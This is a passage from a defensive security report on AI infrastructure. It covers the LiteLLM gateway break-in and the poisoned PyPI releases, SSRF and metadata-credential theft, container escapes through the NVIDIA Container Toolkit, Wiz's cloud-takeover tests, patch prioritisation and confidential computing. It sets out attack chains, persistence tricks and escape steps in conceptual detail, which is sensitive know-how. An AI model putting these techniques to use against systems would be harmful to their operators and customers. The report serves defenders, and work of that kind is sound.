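### A break-in at a LiteLLM gateway

An attacker who can run commands on a gateway doesn't need to forge requests. Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at three kinds of AI software, including one LiteLLM gateway. Its investigators had high confidence that the attackers got in through the gateway's exposed interface. They were less certain of the exact method, but said the evidence was consistent with a chain of two known flaws.

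CVE-2026-42271 was a vulnerability in a LiteLLM function for testing connections to MCP tools. A caller could send a complete configuration for a tool, including the command that starts it, and LiteLLM ran that command. The caller needed a valid gateway key.

CVE-2026-48710 could remove that requirement. It was a flaw in Starlette, a Python library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. Each request has a path, which specifies the function the caller wants, and a Host header, which names the website. Starlette chose the function from the path but rebuilt the full address from the Host header, and some programs based their security checks on the rebuilt address. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-161* (2026), an attacker could put extra path text in the header. A program could then check the login rules for one address and run the function at another.

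Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* confirmed on June 1 that the two flaws together let a stranger run commands on LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 with an old version of Starlette. LiteLLM's developers had released a fix on May 8. Starlette 1.0.1 ignores malformed Host headers, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*. Operators were slow to install the new version, and OSTIF, which supports security work on open-source software, gave this as a reason for publishing more details in *BADHOST* (2026).

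Once inside the gateway that Microsoft investigated, the attackers read its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, where many operators put keys. A script picked out the master key, the provider keys, passwords and the database login, then sent them to the attackers' server. It could send them with any of three programs, in case the network blocked one. The attackers also used the database login to copy the gateway's model settings and virtual keys from a separate database server.

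They took several measures to stay in:

- They added their own key to a service account's list of permitted remote logins, so patching LiteLLM would not have shut them out.
- They gave their programs the names of ordinary system services and made them restart if they stopped.
- They marked files as unchangeable, so that an administrator's attempt to delete them would fail at first.

The attackers also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency with XMRig or a close variant. They adjusted the processor to mine faster and deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks. Mining brings in money immediately, but the keys were probably worth more to them, since each provider key gives access to an account that somebody else pays for.

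Attackers can get into some gateways without such a chain of flaws. Shriki reports that of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways scanned on the public internet, 9.6% (about 295) either required no login or accepted the example master key from the documentation. Like the scans of Ray and other AI software, this one leaves out servers behind a firewall. Attackers look for open gateways. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 16 requests meant to make LiteLLM treat the cloud's metadata service as a model provider, and others meant to extract provider keys through a connection test. An attacker could exploit the connection test only if the gateway had no master key or still used the example one.

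### Which step each defense breaks

The defenses work at different points, so a measure that stops the MLflow attack may do nothing to protect a gateway that is already running an attacker's commands.

| Defense | Step it breaks | MLflow webhook | LMDeploy image address | Commands on LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address check on every connection | The server connects to an internal address | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
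| Hardened metadata service | The service returns credentials | Should stop the theft | Should stop the theft | Helps if the gateway runs in a container |
| Outbound network rules | The server contacts the attacker's machines | Stop the redirect | Stop only the test of internet access | Hinder theft of keys and mining |
| Vault and short-lived keys | The attacker finds keys and uses them later | Little effect | Little effect | Fewer keys to take, and less time to use them |
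| Spending limits | The attacker runs up a bill | No effect | No effect | Cap the loss from a stolen key |

**Address checks** have to examine the connection, not just the text that a user enters. When MLflow 3.15.0 opens a connection, it checks the network address on the other end and, if that address is private, closes the connection before sending any web request. A redirect opens a new connection, which gets the same check, and DNS rebinding fails because MLflow checks the address it has actually reached.

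Even this fix was incomplete. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, can embed an older address in a longer one, and MLflow didn't extract the embedded address before checking whether it was private. According to Endor Labs, several researchers reported four ways around the check, and version 3.16.0 closed them. An allowlist is safer where practical. If the lender's webhooks only need to reach one testing tool, the server can refuse every other destination, including redirects. The lender's chatbot doesn't need to accept image addresses, because customers can upload their payslips directly.

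**Hardened metadata services** require more than a simple request. With IMDSv2, the newer version of AWS's service, a program must first send a PUT request for a token, which ordinary page and image loaders don't do. It must then include the token in a header when it asks for credentials. LMDeploy's image loader could do neither. MLflow's redirects let attackers send two other types of request but not PUT, so IMDSv2 should have protected those credentials too. Sysdig considers IMDSv2 the most cost-effective defense against this kind of flaw. Administrators must also turn off the old version, or attackers can use it instead.

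They can also set a "hop limit" of 1, which keeps the token from reaching a container on the virtual machine's default internal network. This helps even when an attacker can run commands inside the container, as long as they can't break out of it.

The LiteLLM gateway lets administrators create routes that pass requests on to any address and can also forward the caller's headers. Wiz found that such routes defeat IMDSv2, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. Shriki writes that the behavior remains unfixed because it is intentional. That is reasonable if only trusted administrators can create routes, but anyone can create them on a gateway that still has the example master key.

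**Outbound network rules** limit where a server may connect. Sysdig recommends that inference servers reach only model storage and logging services. For MLflow, such a rule would block the first connection to the attacker's public server, so the redirect would never arrive. It would not have stopped the LMDeploy attacker from requesting the metadata service directly, and AWS's usual network rules don't filter traffic to that service. A gateway has to reach its model providers but doesn't need to contact mining pools or unknown servers, so Microsoft advises blocking all outbound traffic by default and allowing only necessary destinations.

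A **vault** is a separate service that stores keys, releases them only to authenticated programs and records each request. Keeping the keys in one would have made the environment variables at the LiteLLM gateway much less useful to the attackers. Encrypting the keys in the gateway's own database, as LiteLLM does, is weaker. *Breaking LiteLLM*, a report by Obsidian Security, points out that an intruder can recover them with another key stored on the same machine.

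A vault does not fully protect the keys either. The gateway must still hold each provider key in memory while using it, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers have queried LiteLLM's running process for its master key. The gateway must also authenticate to the vault. If it does so with its cloud service account, an attacker who steals that account's credentials from the metadata service may be able to open the vault too.

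Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. If the vault issues the gateway a new database password every hour, a copied password is useless by the next day. Many provider keys have no expiry date, so the lender has to rotate them itself by creating a new key, switching the gateway to it and canceling the old one. After a break-in, the lender should replace every credential the gateway could reach, including virtual keys and database passwords.

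The lender should rebuild the gateway from clean software before giving it new keys. In another of the break-ins that Microsoft investigated, attackers altered RAGFlow, a program for answering questions from a company's documents, so that it sent them each new provider key as an administrator entered it. An administrator who rotated the keys on that machine would have sent the attackers the new ones too.

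**Spending limits** reduce the damage from a stolen key. Suppose the lender gives each team a virtual key with a limit of $100 a day. Someone who steals one can spend at most $100 a day, and a team that suddenly reaches its limit may notice the theft. But the gateway enforces that limit, and a thief with the lender's OpenAI key can bypass the gateway by sending requests straight to OpenAI. The lender therefore needs a limit on its OpenAI account too.

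The gateway's limits also depend on ordinary users being unable to gain administrator rights. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let a default low-privilege user become an administrator and run code on the server. Through these flaws, the holder of a $100 virtual key could have used the lender's provider keys directly.

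## Third-party packages, poisoned releases and the speed of patching

In March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines they ran on. This was an easier way to get the keys in LiteLLM gateways than breaking into them one at a time. Requiring a login on the gateway didn't protect the victims, because they had installed the malicious code themselves.

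Updating quickly protects a team against known flaws in legitimate packages but makes the team more likely to install a poisoned release like this one. A known flaw does harm only if an attacker can reach it, and the usual remedy is to update, whereas a poisoned release does harm as soon as it runs.

### Known flaws in honest packages

Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public site. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models and read the lines of code that load packages. They found 482 packages, 94 of which are part of Python itself. A commercial vulnerability database listed 890 flaws in these packages.

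The researchers measured how long each flaw stayed hidden, from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure. The median was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that people examine the packages behind language models less closely.

That may be true, but TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server-management tool Ansible together had 632 of the 890 flaws. Of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021, 200 were in TensorFlow, and one TensorFlow release fixed 117 minor ones. The median therefore partly reflects when TensorFlow's developers looked for bugs. They also document its flaws unusually well, which inflated TensorFlow's share in Lai and colleagues' count too.

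Of the 33 repositories that listed which package versions to install, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Transformers had the worst record, with flaws in 18 of its 22 listed versions. Naming an exact version helped only a little, as 19.8% of exact entries had a known flaw, compared with 28.5% of looser ones such as "version 4.0 or later". The 28.5% probably overstates the danger, because the researchers counted a range if any version in it had a flaw, but an installer normally picks the newest version that fits.

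Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any security-related changes. Those nine made half of their package updates within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest update took 502 days. The other projects may include a lot of research code that nobody maintained after publication, so the lender shouldn't assume that a model's own list of packages is current.

Liu and colleagues describe their results as potential exposure, and none of these figures is a count of systems that someone could break into. A program can load a package without calling the flawed part of it. If the lender's nightly script uses Django only to format dates, the flawed code in Django's login pages is on the machine but never runs. The most common type of flaw in the study, with 262 entries, was denial of service, in which someone makes a program crash or hang. Such a flaw could stop all loan decisions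 if it were in the inference server, but it matters little in a training job that reads only the lender's own tables, because the job gets no input from strangers.

### How a security scanner led to a poisoned LiteLLM

The LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a free tool that searches software for known flaws. Trivy's developers used GitHub workflows, scripts that run automatically when something happens in a repository, such as an outsider proposing a change. According to Trend Micro, an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow in late February 2026 to steal an access token from one of the project's automated accounts.

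Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials. It didn't replace them all at once, so the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On March 19 a group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to alter the component that other projects use to run Trivy on GitHub. The component's releases are marked by tags, which are movable labels that each point to one state of the code. The group pointed 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code that searched the memory of build machines for secrets.

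PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft of LiteLLM's publishing token to the Trivy compromise. The attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so anyone who inspected only the repository would have seen nothing wrong, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server file and ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 put the code in a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough to run it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, model providers' keys, remote-login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then sent them to the attackers' server.

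The first report of the poisoned LiteLLM versions reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time the poisoned versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's normal traffic that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. A poisoned release of telnyx, another popular package, was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

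The download count can exceed the number of victims because automated build systems may download the same package many times a day, often onto temporary machines with little to steal. But one of those machines may have a token for publishing another package, as LiteLLM's build machine did, and the attackers can then poison that package too.

### What pins, hashes and signatures prove

**Version pinning** means naming the exact version to install. A team that had pinned an older LiteLLM didn't get the poisoned releases. But projects that ran Trivy under a pinned tag could still get malicious code, because the attackers had moved the tags to point to it. PyPI therefore recommends pinning GitHub code by its commit hash, which is calculated from the contents and can't be moved to different code.

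A **lock file** records a cryptographic hash of every package, including those that other packages need. The installer calculates the hash of each download and stops if it differs from the recorded one. A match proves that the file is the same one the team recorded, but not that it was harmless. A team that updated its lock file during those two and a half hours would have recorded the hash of a poisoned LiteLLM release, and every later check would have passed.

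Teams can reduce that risk with a **cooldown**, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both LiteLLM versions. It works because researchers and less cautious users examine new releases first, so it would work less well against malicious code that stays inactive for a week. It also delays urgent fixes, although Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip it for security updates by default.

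A **software inventory**, or software bill of materials, lists the components and versions in a program. It doesn't block anything, but it helps after an announcement like LiteLLM's, when the lender needs to know within minutes which of its machines have version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Many of the tools that make these inventories miss libraries packed inside other packages, such as the video decoder that vLLM got through OpenCV. An inventory based on package names also misses copied code, such as the flawed file that SGLang's developers adapted from vLLM.

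In a **signed build**, the build service records which source code it used and which file it produced, then signs the record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades this evidence. Level 1 requires a record, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires the service to isolate builds and keep the signing key away from the build scripts.

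Such a record could have exposed the poisoned LiteLLM, since the attackers bypassed the project's normal build. But this would have worked only if LiteLLM normally published a record with each release and installers refused any release without one. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces the long-lived publishing token with a short-lived one. It also lets users detect a release that came from outside the usual workflow.

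A signed build can still contain malicious code. If a developer accepts a harmful change into the source, the build service will compile it and sign an accurate record of the build. An altered tool that runs during the build, as Trivy did, could also change the output before the service signs it. The signature shows where the file came from, but someone still has to judge whether the source and the build tools are safe.

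**Model signing** applies the same idea to weights. The signer calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files haven't changed. The lender could sign each model at the end of training and have its inference server reject any model without a valid signature, so the server wouldn't load a model that an intruder had swapped into object storage.

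Signing the model would not stop an intruder who had rewritten the repayment records before training, because the lender would sign the resulting model itself. A valid signature on a stranger's pickle file proves who signed it, but the file can still run commands.

### More reports than repairs

Teams that pin their packages have to decide when to change the pins, and the number of reported flaws makes that harder. VulnCheck's count for 2026 reached 100,222 CVEs on November 13, according to Cornelißen. Attackers have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. That share has stayed steady, so the number of exploited flaws has grown with the total.

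The 1.4% is probably somewhat low, because attackers have had little time to use flaws published in October and a catalog can include only attacks that someone noticed. The figure also depends on who is counting. Google's researchers found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). They attribute the rise mainly to attackers turning published flaws into working attacks more quickly.

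VulnCheck reports that the median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's 2026 figures, in which the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. A patch applied after 43 days would come before the median attack but far too late for the fastest ones, such as the LMDeploy attack, which came within a day. Heaton also cites a median of under two days from disclosure to attack, from the security firm Checkmarx, which is too far from VulnCheck's 80 days to describe the same set of flaws.

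Josh Bressers of VulnCheck credits AI-assisted searching with most of this year's increase. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic also scans open-source projects with its Claude models and publishes a running count of the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for November 2:

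| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds from the same analysis that another 4,866 flaws were with maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why VulnCheck's count is lower than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied.

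VulnCheck compares the 217 fixed flaws it counted with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That is unfair because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The fixed share of the 5,087 reported flaws is 4% by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's. Both are low, but more than 60% of the ledger's entries appeared after September 8, so many maintainers had less than two months to respond.

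VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, is better supported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly, without review by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that are public, he rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings, but that rate is weak evidence about reports that skipped review. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Experts have examined curl for years, so it may not be typical.

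VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic's program, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of two that attackers have used.

Sorting vulnerabilities by severity still leaves many to patch urgently. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### What to patch first

The expected harm from a flaw is roughly the chance that someone exploits it before it is patched, multiplied by the damage they could do. The chance depends on whether input from outsiders reaches the flawed code (exposure) and whether attackers are already using the flaw. The damage depends on what the flawed program's service account can read, change or start (privilege).

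If each "yes" on exposure, known attacks or high privilege raises a flaw's expected harm about tenfold, the lender can rank flaws by their number of yeses. It could patch flaws with three within a day, those with two within three days and those with one within 14 days, and leave the rest for the next scheduled update. The tenfold figure is a crude assumption, but it gives an order that a small team can follow.

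| Hypothetical flaw at the lender | Outsiders can reach it | Known attacks | High privilege | Patch within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command execution in an internet-facing LiteLLM gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes, all provider keys | 1 day |
| Command execution in the training scheduler, on a private network | No | Yes | Yes, the whole cluster | 3 days |
| Memory error in the payslip decoder, inside the inference server | Yes | No | Yes, borrower records | 3 days |
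| The same error, with the decoder isolated and without credentials | Yes | No | No | 14 days |
| The same error, in a script that reads only the lender's own charts | No | No | No | Next scheduled update |

The last three rows describe the same flaw, with the same severity score. The scheduler has to be patched within three days even though it is on a private network, because one compromised laptop could be enough to reach it. If the flawed code never runs, like the Django login pages in the nightly script, the patch can wait for the scheduled update regardless of the other answers.

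The US government has adopted a similar rule. Under the directive behind Ray's three-day deadline, which CISA (2026) issued on June 10, federal agencies must fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others. The deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of exploited ones, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and whether they would get partial or full control. The possible deadlines are three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade (陳, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix an exploited flaw on a public system if the attack can be automated or gives full control. FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by December 7, 2026.

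CISA's question about control may understate the danger of stolen credentials. MLflow's webhook flaw appears to give an attacker partial control at most, and agencies had two weeks to fix it, but it could expose keys to much of a company's cloud account. The lender should therefore judge privilege by everything the service account can reach, including other machines.

Official catalogs also miss attacks. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, and saw attackers use five new flaws within 24 hours of their CVE assignments on November 8. CISA's catalog still listed none of OpenEMR's CVEs when Baines (2026) described the attacks on December 4 in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*. A flaw's absence from the catalog is weak evidence that nobody is using it, so the lender should check more than one list and treat published attack code as a "yes".

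A one-day deadline leaves no time for a cooldown, and an attacker could present a poisoned release as an urgent fix. Before installing an urgent fix, the lender can check that the advisory, the source repository and the build record all identify the same version. If they don't match, the lender can take the gateway off the internet or turn off the flawed feature and wait.

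## Separating jobs and customers on shared machines

A poisoned package may run in one of the lender's training jobs before anyone can remove it. How far the damage spreads depends on what separates that job from other programs on the same machine. If the lender rents the machine, some of those programs may belong to other customers.

Renting makes sense because GPUs are expensive and the lender's needs vary. It may use dozens for a few nights while it retrains its model, and only two or three for the rest of the month. A cloud provider can rent the idle ones to other tenants (customers or teams whose work shares machines). Guo and Tomlinson note that providers may also split a single accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) among several tenants so that less of it sits idle. They describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which tenants want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect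 their weights, and the operator has to run code from both without letting it take over the data center.

### From processes to partitioned GPUs

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and gives each running program, or process, its own memory. It also stops one user's processes from reading another user's private files. The processes still share a network connection and much of the file system, and anyone who gains administrator rights can read every file.

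A container is a set of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Linux features called namespaces hide other containers' files, processes and network connections, while cgroups limit how much memory and processor time the container can use. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, which handles requests such as opening a file. Sharing the kernel lets containers start quickly and use little extra memory, but one flaw in it can expose all of them.

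A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor gives it simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel therefore controls only that virtual machine. They need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach other virtual machines on the same computer.

Tenants can share a GPU by taking turns, or the GPU can reserve processors and memory for each tenant, an arrangement NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears a GPU's memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read the data left there. They also cite research in which a Rowhammer attack on a GPU made a model much less accurate. In this attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells change.

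| Layer | What keeps tenants apart | What they still share | How the separation can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Separate memory and user accounts | Kernel, network, many files | One process gains administrator rights |
| Container | Namespaces and cgroups | The host's kernel and GPU driver | A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets up containers |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel and simulated hardware | Hypervisor and physical hardware | A flaw in the hypervisor |
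| GPU partition | Reserved processors and memory | The chip and its driver | Leftover data, or a flaw in the driver |
| Network | Rules on which machines may connect | Cables, switches, internal services | A job gets around the rules and finds services with no login |
| Storage | Separate credentials or encryption keys | Storage servers | A file share accepts anyone on the network |

### Why a GPU container needs privileged help

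A container image, the package of files that a container starts from, should work on any machine, but GPU drivers make this difficult. Part of the driver runs in the host's kernel, and the libraries that programs use to reach the GPU have to be compatible with that part, so the image's author can't know in advance which ones to include.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use the GPU by adding the GPU's device files and the host's driver libraries to each container as it starts, which requires high privileges on the host. Wiz points out that the toolkit does this before the container's security restrictions take full effect. The toolkit also handles files and folders that the image's author created, so a mistake in it can give that author access to the host.

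### A check that came too early

Wiz found such a mistake in 2024. Besides adding the host's libraries, the toolkit took some libraries that were already in the image and made them available in the container's main library folder. It did this by mounting them, which makes a file or folder appear in a second place. CVE-2024-0132 let an attacker's image turn this into an escape:

1. The toolkit listed the libraries in a particular folder of the image and checked that each path stayed inside the container.
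2. It then began to mount them one at a time.
3. The attacker had arranged the image so that the first mount replaced the contents of the folder the toolkit was still working through.
4. A name that had belonged to a harmless file now belonged to a symbolic link, a pointer to another location. This one led out of the container to the top of the host's file system.
5. The toolkit didn't repeat its check, so it mounted all of the host's files inside the container.

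DNS rebinding took advantage of a similar gap in MLflow's webhook check.

The attacker could read the host's files but not change them. Wiz's researchers got around this through Docker, the program that starts containers on many machines. Docker takes commands through a socket, and a read-only mount doesn't block messages to a socket. The researchers used the socket to start a new container with full privileges, which gave them control of the host.

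The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 as affected, along with versions up to 24.6.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Systems that used the Container Device Interface, a different way of adding GPUs to containers, were not affected, because that method doesn't use the faulty code. NVIDIA's first patch, version 1.16.2, could be bypassed. Version 1.17.4 fixed both the original flaw and the bypass, which is tracked separately as CVE-2025-23359.

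The researchers also got host files into a container protected by gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strongly. Taking over the host from there required extra work on some versions of Linux. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier between tenants, such as a virtual machine.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another container escape through the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which the firm reported at a hacking contest in May 2025. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program with high privileges on the host, which accepted environment variables from the container's image. One Linux variable makes a program load an extra library when it starts. The image's author could set it to their own library, and the helper would run that code as root. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. Operators who couldn't update could turn the helper off.

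Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists it as fixed. It is probably fixed, because Wiz's own instructions for installing the corrected toolkit by hand apply only to versions before 25.3.1. A CISA note in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* recorded no exploitation, but CISA wrote it three days after NVIDIA's announcement.

A scan for internet-facing machines wouldn't help the lender prioritize either flaw, because the attack arrives inside an image. Outsiders can reach the flawed code on any machine that runs images from strangers.

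### Other customers' data on Replicate and DigitalOcean

Hosted AI services are paid to run customers' code, so an attacker can run an image on one without tricking anyone. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a 2025 conference talk, Ben-Sasson and Riancho describe how they used CVE-2024-0132 on two such services.

Replicate runs models that customers package as containers. The researchers uploaded a malicious container, escaped from it to the host and found a password there for a central database. Replicate used this database as a queue for users' prompts and the models' answers. With the password, an attacker could have read or altered this traffic for public and private models.

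At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the escape led to credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines. The credentials gave enough access to expose customers' models, source code and stored secrets. The researchers worked with NVIDIA and both providers to fix the problems.

In both cases, the escape gave access to one machine, and credentials on that machine gave access to many other customers. A provider can limit this by giving each machine credentials for only the jobs it is running.

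### From a training job to SAP's whole cluster

The business software company SAP offers a service called AI Core for training and running models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers took over the service without escaping from a container. They used an ordinary customer account to submit a training job, which could run any code by design. A proxy program beside the job blocked almost all access to SAP's internal network, and SAP rejected jobs set to run as root.

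SAP did let a job choose any other user number, including the proxy's. The filter exempted the proxy's own traffic, so a job with that number could connect freely. On the internal network, the researchers found:

- six file shares that needed no login and held customers' code and training data, in folders sorted by customer number;
- a logging server that displayed its own AWS keys, which opened a store of logs from SAP's services and customers' jobs;
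- Tiller, an old tool for installing software on Kubernetes clusters, which accepted commands from anyone.

The researchers used Tiller to find keys that could have let an attacker replace SAP's own container images, and to install a package with administrator rights over the cluster. Customers had stored credentials for their AWS accounts and SAP databases on the cluster, and the researchers confirmed that they could read those for their own account.

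Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024. SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the exposed secrets on February 16, but 12 days later the researchers bypassed that patch using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by May 15. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

SAP had relied on its network for security, as Hadoop's and Ray's developers did. The proxy was a reasonable barrier, but no service behind it required a password. Wiz argues that requiring logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident, which seems right for the file shares and Tiller.

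In a 2024 test of Hugging Face, a malicious pickle model ran the researchers' commands when the company's inference service loaded it. Wiz reports that the container could reach the cloud's metadata service and get the credentials of the machine it was on. The hop limit that can protect a LiteLLM container would have blocked that access too. With the credentials, the researchers could log in to the Kubernetes cluster and read secrets.

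Hugging Face also hosts small applications, and it isolated them well while they ran. But the earlier step that built each application's image could write to a registry shared with other customers, so an attacker could have replaced those customers' images. Wiz recommended requiring a login for the registry and worked with Hugging Face on the repairs. Hugging Face then began using Wiz's monitoring product and vulnerability scanning.

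These four cases show that a customer can't judge a provider's isolation by the restrictions on the customer's own container, which looked strict at SAP until the researchers got past the proxy. Wiz sells cloud security and decides which tests to publish, so the cases don't show how common such weaknesses are.

### The NIST draft and ETSI's requirements

Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, NIST SP 800-239, is one of the first government documents about this kind of infrastructure. NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026 and took comments until September 25. No final version had appeared by early December.

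The draft divides an AI data center into the same four zones as a scientific cluster: computing, storage, access and management. But AI data centers contain far more accelerators, from more manufacturers, and increasingly use Kubernetes. They are also so large that hardware fails daily or even hourly, which makes it harder to notice an attack among the ordinary faults. Some companies spread one training run over several data centers, and attackers may try to intercept the traffic between them.

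The lender can avoid sharing a physical machine with other customers by renting the whole machine, but an earlier tenant may have altered its firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages hardware. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system. Most servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, through which administrators can restart and update them remotely. Someone who takes over this controller can change how the server starts.

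Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", in which every user, device and program must prove its identity and its right to act, even inside the network. They also recommend monitoring traffic between programs, requiring human approval for critical actions, and using hardware that verifies software before it starts. These measures would have helped at SAP. But their draft offers only basic recommendations, as groundwork for later guidelines, and has no specific remedy for uncleared GPU memory or Rowhammer.

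Its claim that AI data centers lack established standards is a little too strong. ETSI, a European standards organization, had announced a specification for AI computing platforms on June 2 (ETSI, 2026). *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (ETSI, 2026) is written for platform designers and distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

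| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an accelerator | Each tenant's share is for that tenant alone and stays within a set quota | Separation by hardware instead of software |
| Tenants' data | No tenant can get at another's content | Each tenant manages its own keys and can't easily tell who else is there |
| Network | Separate traffic for accelerators that tenants reach remotely | Detection of abnormal traffic |
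| Administration | No remote access to an account with root privileges | Detection of unusual activity in privileged accounts |
| Starting up | Secure boot, which rejects altered startup software | Checking a model's integrity before using it |

ETSI is more specific than NIST, especially in banning remote root access and setting quotas. But it only recommends hardware separation, so a provider could in principle comply by using software barriers like those that failed in Wiz's tests, as long as it guaranteed that they work.

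### Confidential computing

All of these measures require the lender to trust the provider, whose administrators control the host and can normally read anything in its memory. Confidential computing removes much of that need by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never have. Newer NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to calculations on the GPU and encrypt data sent between the processor and GPU or between GPUs.

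Encryption alone isn't enough, because a dishonest provider could start a different virtual machine that copies everything it receives. The lender therefore needs remote attestation, which proves what software is running. Suppose it wants to run its inference server on rented GPUs:

1. The lender builds a virtual machine image, calculates the measurement (a hash of its software) that it should produce, and encrypts its model and data with a key that it keeps.
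2. The provider starts the image. The processor measures the software as it loads.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a random number from the lender, so nobody can reuse an old report. The GPU produces a signed report on its own state.
4. The lender's key server checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers and that the measurements match the expected ones.
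5. If they do, it sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, which can then unlock the model and data.

If the provider changes even one measured file, the measurement no longer matches and the key stays with the lender.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows down work. They ran the same work on the same Intel-based server with the protection on and off, using up to eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

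| Work | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, with standard SGLang in an unfavorable mode | 35–39% |
| Language model on one GPU, with adjusted software | Under 1% |
| Large language model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Large language model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

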